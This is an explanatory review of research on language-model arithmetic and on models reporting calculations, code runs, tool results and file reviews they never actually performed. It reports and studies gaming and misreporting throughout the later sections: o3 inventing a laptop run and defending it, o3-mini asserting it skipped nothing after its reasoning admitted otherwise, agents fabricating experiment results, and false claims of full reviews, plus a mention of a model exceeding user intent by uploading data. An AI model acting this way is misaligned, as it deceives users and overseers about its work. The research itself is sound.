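A model can describe a calculation correctly and still get the wrong result. Explaining that you multiply the mass, heat capacity and temperature rise, then divide by 3,600, would not have made the heater answer more accurate. Many textbooks explain that method, but the result for these particular numbers may not appear anywhere in the training text.

In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models two numbers and a full list of steps, so the models didn't need to know the method. Each step was a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The models got 63% of the five-step procedures right and 20% of the 95-step ones. Accuracy also fell by 24 points when a step could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the latest result.

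In many of the failures, the model gave no answer or stopped the procedure early. In models that showed their steps, the share of steps completed before the first mistake fell from 89% to 28%. Some of the drop may have occurred because repeated multiplication and division can make numbers extremely large or small. The models ranged from 1.5 billion parameters to about a trillion, and the weakest failed on procedures of almost every length.

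### How errors add up

Suppose each step of a calculation is right with probability p, and the steps fail independently. The chance that all n steps are right is then pⁿ.

| Steps | 99% right per step | 98% right per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 90% |
| 20 | 82% | 67% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% |

Small differences in per-step reliability matter. By the formula, a model needs to get each step right about 99.7% of the time to get a 20-step calculation right 95% of the time.

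Independence is an approximation that fits some errors fairly well, such as the close carries that Bie and colleagues studied, but fits Panda and colleagues' averages badly. If steps were independent, 63% accuracy over five steps would imply about 91% per step and about 0.02% over 95 steps, but the models averaged 20% over 95 steps. One reason for the gap is that the average mixes strong and weak models, and the strong ones keep getting answers right at lengths where the weak ones get none.

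Steps also differ in difficulty. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a few key tokens account for most of the risk of error. Suppose one step in a 20-step calculation fails 20% of the time and the others never fail. The average error rate is 1% and the calculation succeeds 80% of the time, close to the 82% in the table. If the calculation has 80 more steps that never fail, it still succeeds 80% of the time, whereas it would succeed only 37% of the time if each of the 100 steps had a 1% error rate.

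Errors can also make later errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models did worse on later steps when their earlier output contained more mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not. This effect doesn't change the chance of a flawless calculation, because it only begins after the first mistake, but it makes recovery harder.

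Self-correction can keep an error in a model's reasoning from producing a wrong answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took reasoning that had led to a right answer, planted an error in one step, and had the model continue from there. The model carried the error through to a wrong answer in 28% of cases. It openly corrected the error in 27%, and in the other 45% it reached the right answer without mentioning the error.

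If only 28% of errors carry through to the result, a step that is 99% reliable spoils the result 0.28% of the time. Twenty such steps then give a correct result about 95% of the time instead of 82%. At 98% reliability per step, the figure is 89% instead of 67%. These estimates are probably too optimistic, because the model had already solved the test problems once, and its own errors are more likely on problems it finds hard. Silent recovery also leaves a false number in the text, which lowers factual precision even though the conclusion is right.

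### Everyday calculations

*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda et al., 2025) tested five chatbots on 500 everyday calculations in October 2025. Most of the researchers work for Omni Calculator, a company that makes online calculators, and they used its calculators to mark the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63.0% right, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52.0%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%. The models did best on mathematics and unit conversions (60–83%) and poorly on physics (27–44%).

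| Type of error | Share of all errors |
|---|---|
| Rounding or precision | 34.7% |
| Calculation | 33.4% |
| Wrong formula or method | 13.4% |
| Wrong assumption | 11.8% |
| Wrong input values | 4.7% |
| Incomplete answer | 1.3% |
| Refusal | 0.6% |
| Hallucination | 0.1% |
| Wrong unit | 0.0% |

Some of the errors were serious. Asked for the odds of matching five of six lottery numbers drawn from 76, ChatGPT-5 gave 1 in 401,397 instead of 1 in 520,521. But an answer counted as right only if it matched the calculator's display exactly, and many of the rounding errors made no practical difference, such as a body mass index of 31.8 instead of 31.9 or a savings balance that was $1.82 too low on about $53,892. If answers with rounding errors counted as correct, average accuracy would rise from about 54% to about 70%.

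At least one answer marked wrong is a reasonable response to an ambiguous question. The question is how much a 35-year-old with $40,000 will have at 67 after saving $500 a month at 7% a year, compounded annually. The official answer is $1,009,919.76, and Grok 4 gave $1,056,211.38. Herambourg and colleagues blame a slip in compounding the $40,000, but that slip is only about $48. Grok's total is correct to the cent if each year's $6,000 is deposited at the start of the year instead of the end, which the question doesn't specify.

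The 0.0% for wrong units also depends on how errors are classified. Herambourg and colleagues count treating an annual interest rate as a monthly one as a wrong input. They count failing to convert a temperature to kelvins as a wrong assumption, though many engineers would call that a unit error.

### Invented figures in financial summaries

ORCA's questions supply nearly all the numbers a model needs, so it has little need to invent any. Readers of company report summaries, however, expect revenue and growth figures even when the source gives none. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) tested three versions of Mistral-7B on 240 short financial texts: the original model, one trained on financial writing, and one trained on financial writing, financial questions and calculation exercises.

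The table groups invented figures into three levels by how hard they are to detect. Its last three columns show the share of summaries that the software flagged at each level.

| Level and example | How to find it | Original | Financial writing | Writing, questions and calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt: "USD 1.3 billion" | Search for currency amounts | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Covert but explicit: "3.3 billion" | Extract every number and compare it with the source | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
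| Implicit: "maintained stable debt levels" | Interpret the sentence | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

In one case, the source text included a 142% growth figure for data-centre revenue but no dollar amounts. The original model repeated the 142%. Both retrained versions gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion and growth between 11% and 14%. These figures look like memorised phrases, since "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of all summaries by the version with calculation training.

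The percentages in the table are rough because the software also flagged genuine figures. Most of the original model's 17.9%, for example, came from accurate paraphrases. The clearest evidence comes from the 120 texts that contained no absolute amounts, so any currency amount in their summaries had no basis in the text. The original model added a currency amount to 0.8% of those summaries, the version trained on financial writing to 96.7%, and the version with calculation training to 90.0%.

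Li and Liu conclude that calculation training makes models invent figures more often. The overall rates support this, but the 120 clearest cases don't, and the third version also had extra training on financial questions. The experiment does show that calculation training didn't eliminate the problem. It used a single small model, so it can't show how often leading models invent figures.

### Is "hallucination" the right word?

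These papers use the word for different things. In ORCA it means invented data, constants or references. Li and Liu use it for figures that the source doesn't support, and Shao and colleagues include ordinary arithmetic slips such as −5,241 for −5,240. ORCA's 0.1% and Li and Liu's 90.8% don't conflict, because they measure different errors on different tasks.

Nearly every wrong number in this section is a hallucination under the broad definition, which covers any plausible statement that is false or has no basis. But readers can't tell from that label what to check. If an error is labeled "miscalculated", they know to redo the sum, and if it is labeled "invented", they know to ask for a source. It makes sense to keep "hallucination" for numbers with no basis and to name the other errors by their origin.

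### Newer models, with and without tools

Arithmetic without tools was still unreliable in leading models from early 2026. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested three of them on basic tasks such as adding, comparing and converting numbers:

| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
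| Gemini 3, extended reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

Extended reasoning made Gemini 3 much more accurate on longer numbers, but it used about 21 times as many tokens and slightly lowered accuracy on shorter ones. Scores on bare arithmetic are a poor guide to performance on word problems. GPT-5.4 came last in this table but got 96.8% on a set of school-level word problems, ahead of the other two models.

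Most current chatbots can run code, which makes long additions easy. In Bie and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code was the only system whose accuracy stayed close to 100% as the numbers got longer. In *The Endless Exam* (2026), three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5, scored higher on difficult mathematical constructions when they had code and web access, though the test doesn't separate the benefit of code from that of web search.

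Gemini's remaining errors with code occurred because it sometimes didn't use the tool and sometimes miscopied the result. Code also can't fix a wrong formula, assumption or input, and these made up 30% of the errors in ORCA. A model that ran a script for the heater question would still get the wrong energy if it entered 60 degrees as the temperature rise instead of 45.

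## What happens when a model describes a calculation it never ran?

The answer usually reads as if the model had run the calculation, and the figure may even be right. Models with no way to run code have described the output of programs, and models with working tools have reported results without using those tools. How often this happens depends on both the model and the software around it.

### Four ways to reach 10.5 kWh

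Suppose a model gives the correct energy for the water heater, 10.5 kWh. It could have produced that answer in four ways:

| Case | What the model did | What it writes | Is the account true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed code | Sent a script to an interpreter, which returned 10.475 | "A short script gives 10.5 kWh" | Yes |
| Worked sum | Multiplied and divided step by step in its reasoning | "Mass × heat capacity × rise gives 10.5 kWh" | Yes |
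| Guess with a method attached | Wrote a likely figure, then described the usual method | "Mass × heat capacity × rise gives 10.5 kWh" | The method is valid, but the model didn't use it |
| Fabricated execution | Ran nothing | "A short script gives 10.5 kWh" | No |

A model's description of running a script or multiplying numbers reads the same even if the model ran no script or only guessed the product.

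In fabricated execution, a model claims to have run code that it never ran, but the number it reports may still be correct. For example, it can multiply correctly in its reasoning and then say the result came from a script that doesn't exist. Misattribution is a different fault, in which the number came from a real run but the answer names the wrong one.

People who see only a model's answer can miss that it never ran the calculation it describes. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, compared the verdicts of three annotators with an automatic check of which tools each model had used. The two disagreed on 18 of 85 answers. In eight of these, the model had run no tool but described a plausible result, and most of the annotators accepted it. The annotators had only a short description of each task to judge against, so they couldn't have known what the tool would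 have returned.

### Why a correct number proves little

A right answer is weak evidence of a real run if the model would often have been right anyway. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a model did or didn't run code, and that it gets this kind of sum right 99% of the time with code and 90% without. After seeing a right answer, the reader should put the chance that code ran at

0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.52

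This is barely above the starting value of 0.5, which a wrong answer would lower to 0.09. As models get better at mental arithmetic, a right answer becomes even weaker evidence of how they got it.

A model can also describe a valid method that it didn't use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the model's internal activity estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

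The tracing relies on a simplified stand-in for the model, so this picture of its arithmetic is approximate. The mismatch isn't good evidence of dishonesty, because the model probably can't inspect its own internal steps, and the schoolbook method is the explanation that appears most often in its training data. But the finding makes it harder to tell a worked sum from a guess, because the steps a model writes down may not be the ones that produced the number.

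OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which a model takes a shortcut but its final output still looks correct. The paper proposes training models to report their shortcuts.

### Chatbots with nothing to run code on

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examined real conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a free chatbot built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The chatbot could only exchange text, yet users asked it to run code in 84 of the conversations and to do mathematics in 85.

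One user gave it 11 numbers and asked which of them add up to 389. The chatbot wrote a suitable script, followed by a block labelled "Output" with two combinations:

- 30 + 105 + 248 + 6
- 248 + 101 + 26 + 14

Both do add up to 389, so checking only the addition would reveal nothing wrong, but neither 6 nor 14 was on the user's list. The script could not have printed this output, so in this case a reader can tell from the text alone that the run never happened.

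Other invented output contains no such clue. In a chess-like game, a user asked the chatbot to call a random function to choose a rook's moves. It replied, "The random function returned the number 3", but any whole number from 1 to 8 would have looked just as genuine. After several questions, it admitted that its numbers were "purely hypothetical examples".

The chatbot explicitly said it couldn't do something in 36% of the conversations about running code and 26% of those about mathematics. The rest weren't all fabrications, because O'Brien and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I cannot", which misses softer warnings, and because the chatbot could often predict the output of simple code correctly.

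Reasoning models have produced similar claims. In April 2025, Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at Transluce, a research lab, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. They found 71 conversations in which an early version of OpenAI's o3 described running code on its own laptop. The model has no laptop, and it had no code tool in their tests. When challenged, it defended its false claims at length. The 71 conversations are a count of cases, so they don't show how often this happens.

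The released o3 can run Python while it reasons, according to OpenAI's system card, so its claims to have run code are harder to judge. A statement such as "I ran this in Python" may be true, and only a record of the session can show whether it is.

Halstead and Westover tested o3-mini, a smaller model, with a short program that finds prime factors by trying each possible divisor in turn. They asked the model for the program's output on 6,340,427, told it to skip no steps, and asked it to report afterwards whether it had skipped any. The number is 1,861 × 3,407, so the program would try 1,860 divisors before finding the first factor.

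The model consistently found no factors, and its answers often included an assurance that it had skipped nothing. In the published conversation, a summary of the model's reasoning contains an admission that it had skipped steps, followed by a decision to say the opposite. The researchers chose that example because the admission was so blatant, which means it shows that this can happen but not how often.

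### Agents that had tools

A model that has tools may not use them. Gurram tested 13 older models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tasks. In one condition, the test software replaced a detail in the model's first tool call with a wrong one, such as a different city. Gurram counted a run as fabricated if the model received no tool output but still reported a result that only a tool could supply.

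The rate was 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. These are percentages of all runs in that condition, not just those with wrong answers. They are minimums, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that an LLM judge flagged.

Fabrication can greatly inflate a score that depends only on wording. On ordinary tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when the scorer looked for words from the task description in the answer, but 5.6% when the scorer checked the tool calls and the values they returned.

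A model can invent more when it reports a scientific experiment. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carry out machine-learning experiments using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An LLM judge with access to the code found that the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data in eight of ten tasks. The often-quoted figure of 80% comes from only these ten hand-picked tasks and a model released in early 2025.

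The logs show that this often started with a crash or a missing software package. The agent then generated simulated results in place of real ones, even when its instructions told it not to fabricate. Some code did run in these cases, but it wasn't the experiment, so someone has to check what a script did as well as whether the log shows it finished.

When three models each took ten projects from idea to finished paper, with Claude Code running the experiments, LLM judges gave the papers 7.4 to 7.8 out of 10 for clarity but only 3.4 to 4.1 for soundness. Human reviewers caught some invented results by noticing implausible values, a method that would miss plausible ones. One reviewer pointed out that random sampling should have scored about 0.5, but the paper reported 0.65.

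### Models from 2026

The best recent measurement tests models' claims about which files they had read. Like a claim to have run a calculation, these are reports of what the model did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of documents or code. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had appeared in the model's context, then compared this record with the model's final report.

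| Model | Runs that missed at least one file | Of these, falsely claimed a full review | Of these, didn't mention the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% |
| All 12 models | 68% | 53% | 28% |

Gemini's row covers only 40 runs because Gemini refused three of the five tasks. Grok rarely made an outright false claim, but it usually didn't mention the gap in its report, which can mislead a reader just as much.

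Models that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for models that had opened every file. The percentages in the table shouldn't be applied to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

Figures from everyday use are much lower, though they measure something narrower. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. That figure covers making up research results as well as other behaviour, such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services, so the rate of invented results alone must be lower unless OpenAI's checks missed many of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports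 that the GPT-5.6 models go beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did.

None of these figures shows how often a current model claims to have run a calculation it didn't run. Models that can run code have less need to invent its output, but the file-review results are a good reason not to assume they always report their work accurately.

### Faults in the interface

Some fabrication comes largely from the software that connects a model to its tools. Gurram's test software let a model write a tool request and a final answer in the same message. When a message contained a final answer, the software ended the run without carrying out the request, so the result in the answer was in effect the model's prediction.

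This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model made no tool call. The interface also affected tool use, since Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with the standard function-calling method. But the software can't be the whole cause, because GPT-4o called a tool in every run under the same conditions.

A second kind of fault is a tool that fails without reporting an error. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 questions that it could answer only with a tool, then made every tool call return something unusable. The model never invented a value or gave a false excuse when the tool returned an error message, but it did one or the other 19% of the time on average when the tool reported success without supplying a usable value. The rate ranged from 3.5% when the reply was cut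 off to 45.3% when the value was replaced by "[REDACTED]".

The 45.3% probably overstates the danger, because it includes answers that repeat the unusable text. "The balance is [REDACTED]" is a bad answer, but it would fool far fewer readers than an invented balance of $4,182.30.

To fix this, Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions, requiring the model to state before answering whether retrieval had succeeded or failed. The overall rate fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. This suggests that the model could usually detect a failed call but didn't always report it unprompted.

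Users' bug reports fit this pattern, though they are weaker evidence. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) collects cases where a model described the output of commands that were cancelled or appeared to return nothing.

### Imitation of human reports

Imitation is a better explanation than interface faults for why a model would claim to own a laptop. In the text that models learn from, people who write "I ran this and got 42" have usually run something, often on their own computer. A model that continues text in the same style will produce that sentence whether or not it ran anything.

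In one conversation that O'Brien and colleagues studied, a user ran a script and got a different total from the chatbot's. The chatbot replied that "Manual calculations are prone to human error", an excuse that would be more natural from a person than from a program.

Such details also seem unlikely to earn a model more reward, since a user who wants a correct result has no reason to care whether the code ran on a laptop. If rewards alone drove these claims, we would expect claims that make the answer look more reliable, such as claims of extra tests. Imitation is therefore probably the main cause of the stranger claims, but it doesn't explain the o3-mini conversation, in which the model's reasoning recorded that it had skipped steps and its answer then contradicted this.

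### Rewards for looking finished

During training, a grader that sees only the final answer can't distinguish a calculation the model ran from one it only described. If graders prefer answers that report complete work, a model can earn the same reward by claiming to have done the work as by doing it. Claiming takes less effort, especially on long or tedious tasks.

Smyth and colleagues describe two ways a model could come to report calculations it never ran. Training may directly reward false claims that graders fail to catch. Or the training tasks may be so easy that the model always does what it reports, so it never learns that the work matters more than the report. The second problem would appear only later, on harder tasks. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

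Halstead and Westover looked for the effect of rewards by comparing o1 with o1-preview, which they say OpenAI built without a stage of reward-based training. Across five versions of the factoring prompt, their table shows o1 falsely claiming to have followed the program in 123 of 150 answers and o1-preview in 61 of about 150. The rates in their text, 27% and 6.7%, are much lower than those in the table. In both sets of figures, o1 has the higher rate, but the two models may also have differed in other training.

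They also suggest that a model is more likely to lie about its method when it is confident of the answer. Removing a comment that implied the number was prime made false assurances less common with o3-mini, but had the opposite effect with o1-preview, where admissions fell from 11 of 30 answers to 3. The idea may be right for o3-mini, but it doesn't seem to be a general rule.

Changing the rewards gives better evidence. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes giving the model tasks that it couldn't complete, for example because a tool was broken, and rewarding it for admitting this. The table shows how often the new model and o3 misrepresented what they had done in three tests:

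| Test | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Web search with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Question about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

The improvement is large, but GPT-5 differs from o3 in more than this training. The result also shows only that rewards can reduce the problem, not that rewards caused it. The effect may be limited to tasks like those used in training. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models after this change, and 94% of their incomplete file reviews were still misleading. The training tasks were impossible, while the file reviews were only tedious, so a model could have learned to admit that a tool is broken without learning to admit that it stopped early.

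### Deception

Whether a fabricated run counts as deception depends on the definition. OpenAI's card applies the word to any answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. By that definition, every fabricated run is deceptive, even one that results entirely from imitation.

A narrower definition requires the model to have registered the truth and then stated something else. Judging from a summary of its reasoning, the o3-mini conversation fits this definition. OpenAI also used an automatic monitor to check models' reasoning for deception in conversations typical of real use. It flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. In a separate test, about one in five of the monitor's flags was a false alarm. Some flagged responses had only minor faults, such as missing citations, so the share with an invented calculation was smaller.

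In most other cases, nobody has shown what the model registered. A model that continues after a command is cancelled may just have produced the most likely text, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained its addition. Deception in the narrower sense therefore seems real, but researchers have established it in only a few cases.

An evaluator can score these reports without judging intent. *PEN-STACK* (2026), a set of tools for language models that help design changes to genomes, counts a stated number as supported only if a recorded tool call produced it. The method is meant for quantities that no model can compute without a tool. In the water heater example, it would reject 10.5 kWh whether the model had worked it out correctly in its reasoning or guessed.

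## What does scoring show when models must run the calculation?

In execution-grounded scoring, the model submits a program and the evaluator runs it. The score depends only on what the program returns, so the model gets no credit for claiming to have done a calculation. In these tests, the best current models get most textbook calculations right, and many of the remaining errors come from programs that run properly but use the wrong method.

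For the water-heater question, a model might submit this:

```
def solve(litres=200, start=15, end=60):
    energy = litres * 4.19 * (end - start) / 3600
    return {"1": {"value": energy, "unit": "kWh"}}
```

The program returns 10.475 kWh. The model could write "7.8 kWh" in the surrounding text and still pass, and adding "I confirmed this figure with a short script" would not raise its score.

### Program-aided prompting

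Researchers first asked models to write programs to get better answers. In program-aided prompting, the model writes its reasoning as a program and an interpreter does the arithmetic. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. On school word problems, accuracy rose from 65.6% with written reasoning to 72.0% with programs. When the problems contained large numbers, it rose from 23.1% to 61.2%.

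Most of that second gain came from arithmetic. Gao and colleagues compared the model's written reasoning on 25 problems with and without the large numbers, and it was nearly identical in 16. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) used a similar method, which beat written reasoning by about 12% on average across eight sets of mathematical and financial questions.

### How AtmosCoder-Bench works

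*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to measure models rather than improve them. Its benchmark, AtmosCoder-Bench, has 436 problems from 13 textbooks on atmospheric and environmental science. A model receives only the problem and must return a `solve()` function, which the test software runs with a ten-second limit.

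An answer *a* passes if it is within 5% of the reference *e*, after any conversion of units:

|a − e| / |e| ≤ 0.05

For the heater, any value from 9.95 to 11.0 kWh would pass. Some problems ask for up to fourteen quantities, and a model must get all of them right. It has up to five attempts to supply a program that runs, but it can't retry after a wrong answer.

The researchers fixed the reference answers in five steps:

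1. A language model wrote a reference program after seeing only the problem.
2. Models from two other developers solved the problem independently, and all three had to agree.
3. If the textbook had a printed answer, the researchers compared it with the agreed value, which exposed some misprints. If it had none, the agreed value became the reference.
4. Software checked that the program really calculated its answer, for example by changing the inputs and looking for answers typed in as constants.
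5. An expert worked through the calculation again.

They also rewrote 169 problems to remove formulas and constants that the textbook wording gave away. Without these hints, GPT-5.5's accuracy on the problems fell by only 1.8 percentage points, but a small Qwen model's fell by 18.5, so scores on the original wording had greatly understated the difference between the two models.

Each problem also has variants. One problem gives a city's dimensions, the wind speed and the sulphur dioxide emissions, and asks for the gas's concentration in the air. The answer is 19.75 µg/m³. A numeric variant changes the inputs, and the reference program recalculates the answer as 18.15. A reworded variant keeps the original numbers but describes a sensor above a box-shaped urban area. The 346 problems that allow new numbers have five numeric variants each, for a total of 1,730. There are also 2,180 reworded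 variants.

A model that had memorised the textbook answers would do worse on the numeric variants. No model did significantly worse on either kind of variant, though the test could miss a difference of less than about two points. On 12 problems, at least two models gave the original answer to a changed question, which is a sign of memorisation.

### Accuracy across models

Ran and colleagues tested nine general models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, which makes 16 configurations. Average accuracy over three runs ranged from 41.1% for Qwen-2.5-72B, an older model, to 97.6% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning. Two versions of ClimateGPT, a model trained for climate research, scored 0.8% and 3.1%, mainly because they often failed to write a working program.

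The averages don't show how much results varied between runs. DeepSeek-V4-flash without reasoning averaged 81.7%, solving 91.5% of the problems at least once but only 69.5% in all three runs. A user who asks once can't tell which problems the model solves reliably.

The top two scores, from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, may be slightly too high because both models also helped determine the reference answers. A problem without a printed answer could enter the benchmark only if both had already solved it.

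### Multiple choice and calculation

Multiple-choice tests make models look better at calculation than they are. Ran and colleagues tested this on 670 questions from *AtmosSci-Bench* (2025), an earlier benchmark. In one version, the model chose from four options. In the other, it had to calculate the answer with a program. The researchers corrected the multiple-choice scores for guessing:

corrected score = (p − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4)

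GPT-5.5 chose the right option 80.1% of the time, which gives a corrected score of 73.5%. In the table, a program's calculated answer counts as right if it is within 20% of the reference, a deliberately lenient threshold.

| Model | Multiple choice, corrected | Calculated | Gap in points | Gap without faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 92.7% | 61.9% | 30.8 | 15.5 |
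| GPT-5.5 | 73.5% | 53.0% | 20.5 | 12.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 84.1% | 45.8% | 38.3 | 26.7 |

Ran and colleagues report an overstatement of 12 to 39 points, but the upper end includes questions with faulty answer keys. They found faults in 19 of the 67 question templates. When a key is wrong, a correct calculation is marked wrong, but a model choosing from a list can still pick the option that matches the key. The last column is therefore the better guide, although it covers only three models.

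Some of the remaining gap comes from stricter marking, since a program has to get every part of a question right, while a multiple-choice answer is a single letter. But the options also help the model. In some responses it calculated a wrong value, noted that the value wasn't on the list, and chose the nearest option.

### Prose and code

Having to write a program made little difference to accuracy for models that can program. Ran and colleagues also had six configurations solve the 436 problems in prose, with no code:

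| Configuration | Program | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, with reasoning | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.8% | 88.1% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B, with reasoning | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 79.4% | 80.3% |

The largest difference is 3 points, and two configurations did slightly better in prose. Part of GPT-5.5's 2-point gain with reasoning came about because seven prose attempts reached the output limit before giving an answer. Program-aided prompting made a much bigger difference in 2022, when models were far worse at arithmetic.

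The main benefit of programs is that people can inspect the calculation and find the exact line where it went wrong. One problem asks for the flow of water vapour near a cloud droplet. Vapour moves from moist air to drier air, so the answer needs a minus sign. The sign was missing from 12 of 18 prose answers and 4 of 18 programs. In one of those programs, Qwen-3.6-27B wrote the correct law in a comment, added "take the magnitude", and dropped the sign in the next line.

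### Fabricated runs

Running the programs also lets evaluators check a model's claims. Ran and colleagues searched the stored answers for wording that claimed a completed run. The search flagged 26 answers, and two experts confirmed ten as fabricated. Eight of these came from the ClimateGPT models and two from Qwen-3.6-27B.

In one case, ClimateGPT-70B added to its answer an invented session in which a grading program returned 1,500,000. The model's real program returned the correct value, 0.000005, so the answer passed. It would have failed if the evaluators had scored the number in the text. In another case, Qwen-3.6-27B listed nine results and wrote "The code produces these." The figures first differed from the program's real output at the seventh digit, so the model had predicted them closely without running anything.

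Ten is a minimum, because a word search misses claims in unexpected wording and this one didn't cover the models' reasoning. The search found no cases in leading models, but it covered only models tested in both prose and code, which left out Gemini, Kimi and several others.

### The smoke-plume problem

A model can also run a real calculation and give the wrong name for its method. In one problem, a factory called the Dogpatch Skunk Works emits 10 grams of trimethylamine, a smelly gas, per hour from a 10-metre stack. The wind blows at 2 m/s on a totally overcast night, and people can smell the gas at 5 × 10⁻⁷ g/m³. The task is to find how far downwind they can smell it.

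The standard model treats the gas as a plume that spreads out as it travels. Directly downwind at ground level, the concentration is

C = Q / (π u σ_y σ_z) × exp(−H² / (2σ_z²))

Here Q is the emission rate, u the wind speed and H the height of the stack. The plume's sideways spread σ_y and vertical spread σ_z grow with distance, and published charts and formulas give their values. The problem asks for the Pasquill–Gifford coefficients in the form published by Turner. The reference answer uses a formula fitted to Turner's curves, but many models used a different set of formulas, by Briggs:

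| | Fit to Turner's curves | Briggs |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways spread at 500 m | 36.6 m | 39.0 m |
| Vertical spread at 500 m | 18.4 m | 22.7 m |
| Distance at which the smell fades | 0.545 km | 0.470 km |

Briggs's plume spreads faster, so the smell fades sooner. The answer is about 14% too short and fails the 5% test. Only 2 of 48 attempts passed.

Ran and colleagues found 23 stored answers that used Briggs's formulas, and 21 of these wrongly attributed the coefficients to Turner. Strong models such as GPT-5.5 with reasoning did the rest of the calculation correctly. Other models made different mistakes. DeepSeek-V4-pro assumed that air is always stable at night, although thick cloud keeps the ground from cooling and leaves the air neutral. Qwen-3.5-397B started from one of Briggs's formulas but replaced part of it with an invented exponent.

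The result of 2 out of 48 is little evidence about the models' ability. Ran and colleagues exclude the problem from their statistics on what models can't do, because the reference is only one of several published fits to the same charts. For the same reason, the wrong label is less serious than their main text suggests when it describes the label as making the answer look compliant. Still, a reader who needed Turner's coefficients would have been misled, and couldn't have detected the switch from the final number alone.

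*SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar substitution in research-level programming. One problem specified an unusual version of an equation, and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 all used the textbook version without mentioning the change. When the instructions repeated the equation at the step where the models had to program it, they used the specified version.

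### Trap problems

Ran and colleagues tested this reliance on familiar methods with 67 trap problems. Each changes one condition of an ordinary problem so that the usual method gives a wrong answer. A trap version of the heater question could start with 200 kg of ice at 0 °C. Multiplying the mass, heat capacity and temperature rise gives 14.0 kWh, but melting the ice takes another 18.6 kWh.

In one trap, the air gets warmer towards the east, and the model must calculate how quickly the wind changes the local temperature. The trap replaces the original problem's "east wind", which blows from the east and brings warmer air, with an "eastward wind", which blows towards the east and brings cooler air. In 8 of 27 runs, the model's answer had the sign that is correct for the original problem.

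The researchers calculated the expected wrong answer to each trap in advance, so they could tell whether a model had fallen for it or failed for some other reason. They also measured how often each model failed a trap after solving the ordinary version:

| Configuration | Traps solved | Traps failed after solving the ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 96.0% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 96.5% | 3% |
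| GPT-5.5 | 88.6% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 72.6% | 21% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 57.2% | 36% |

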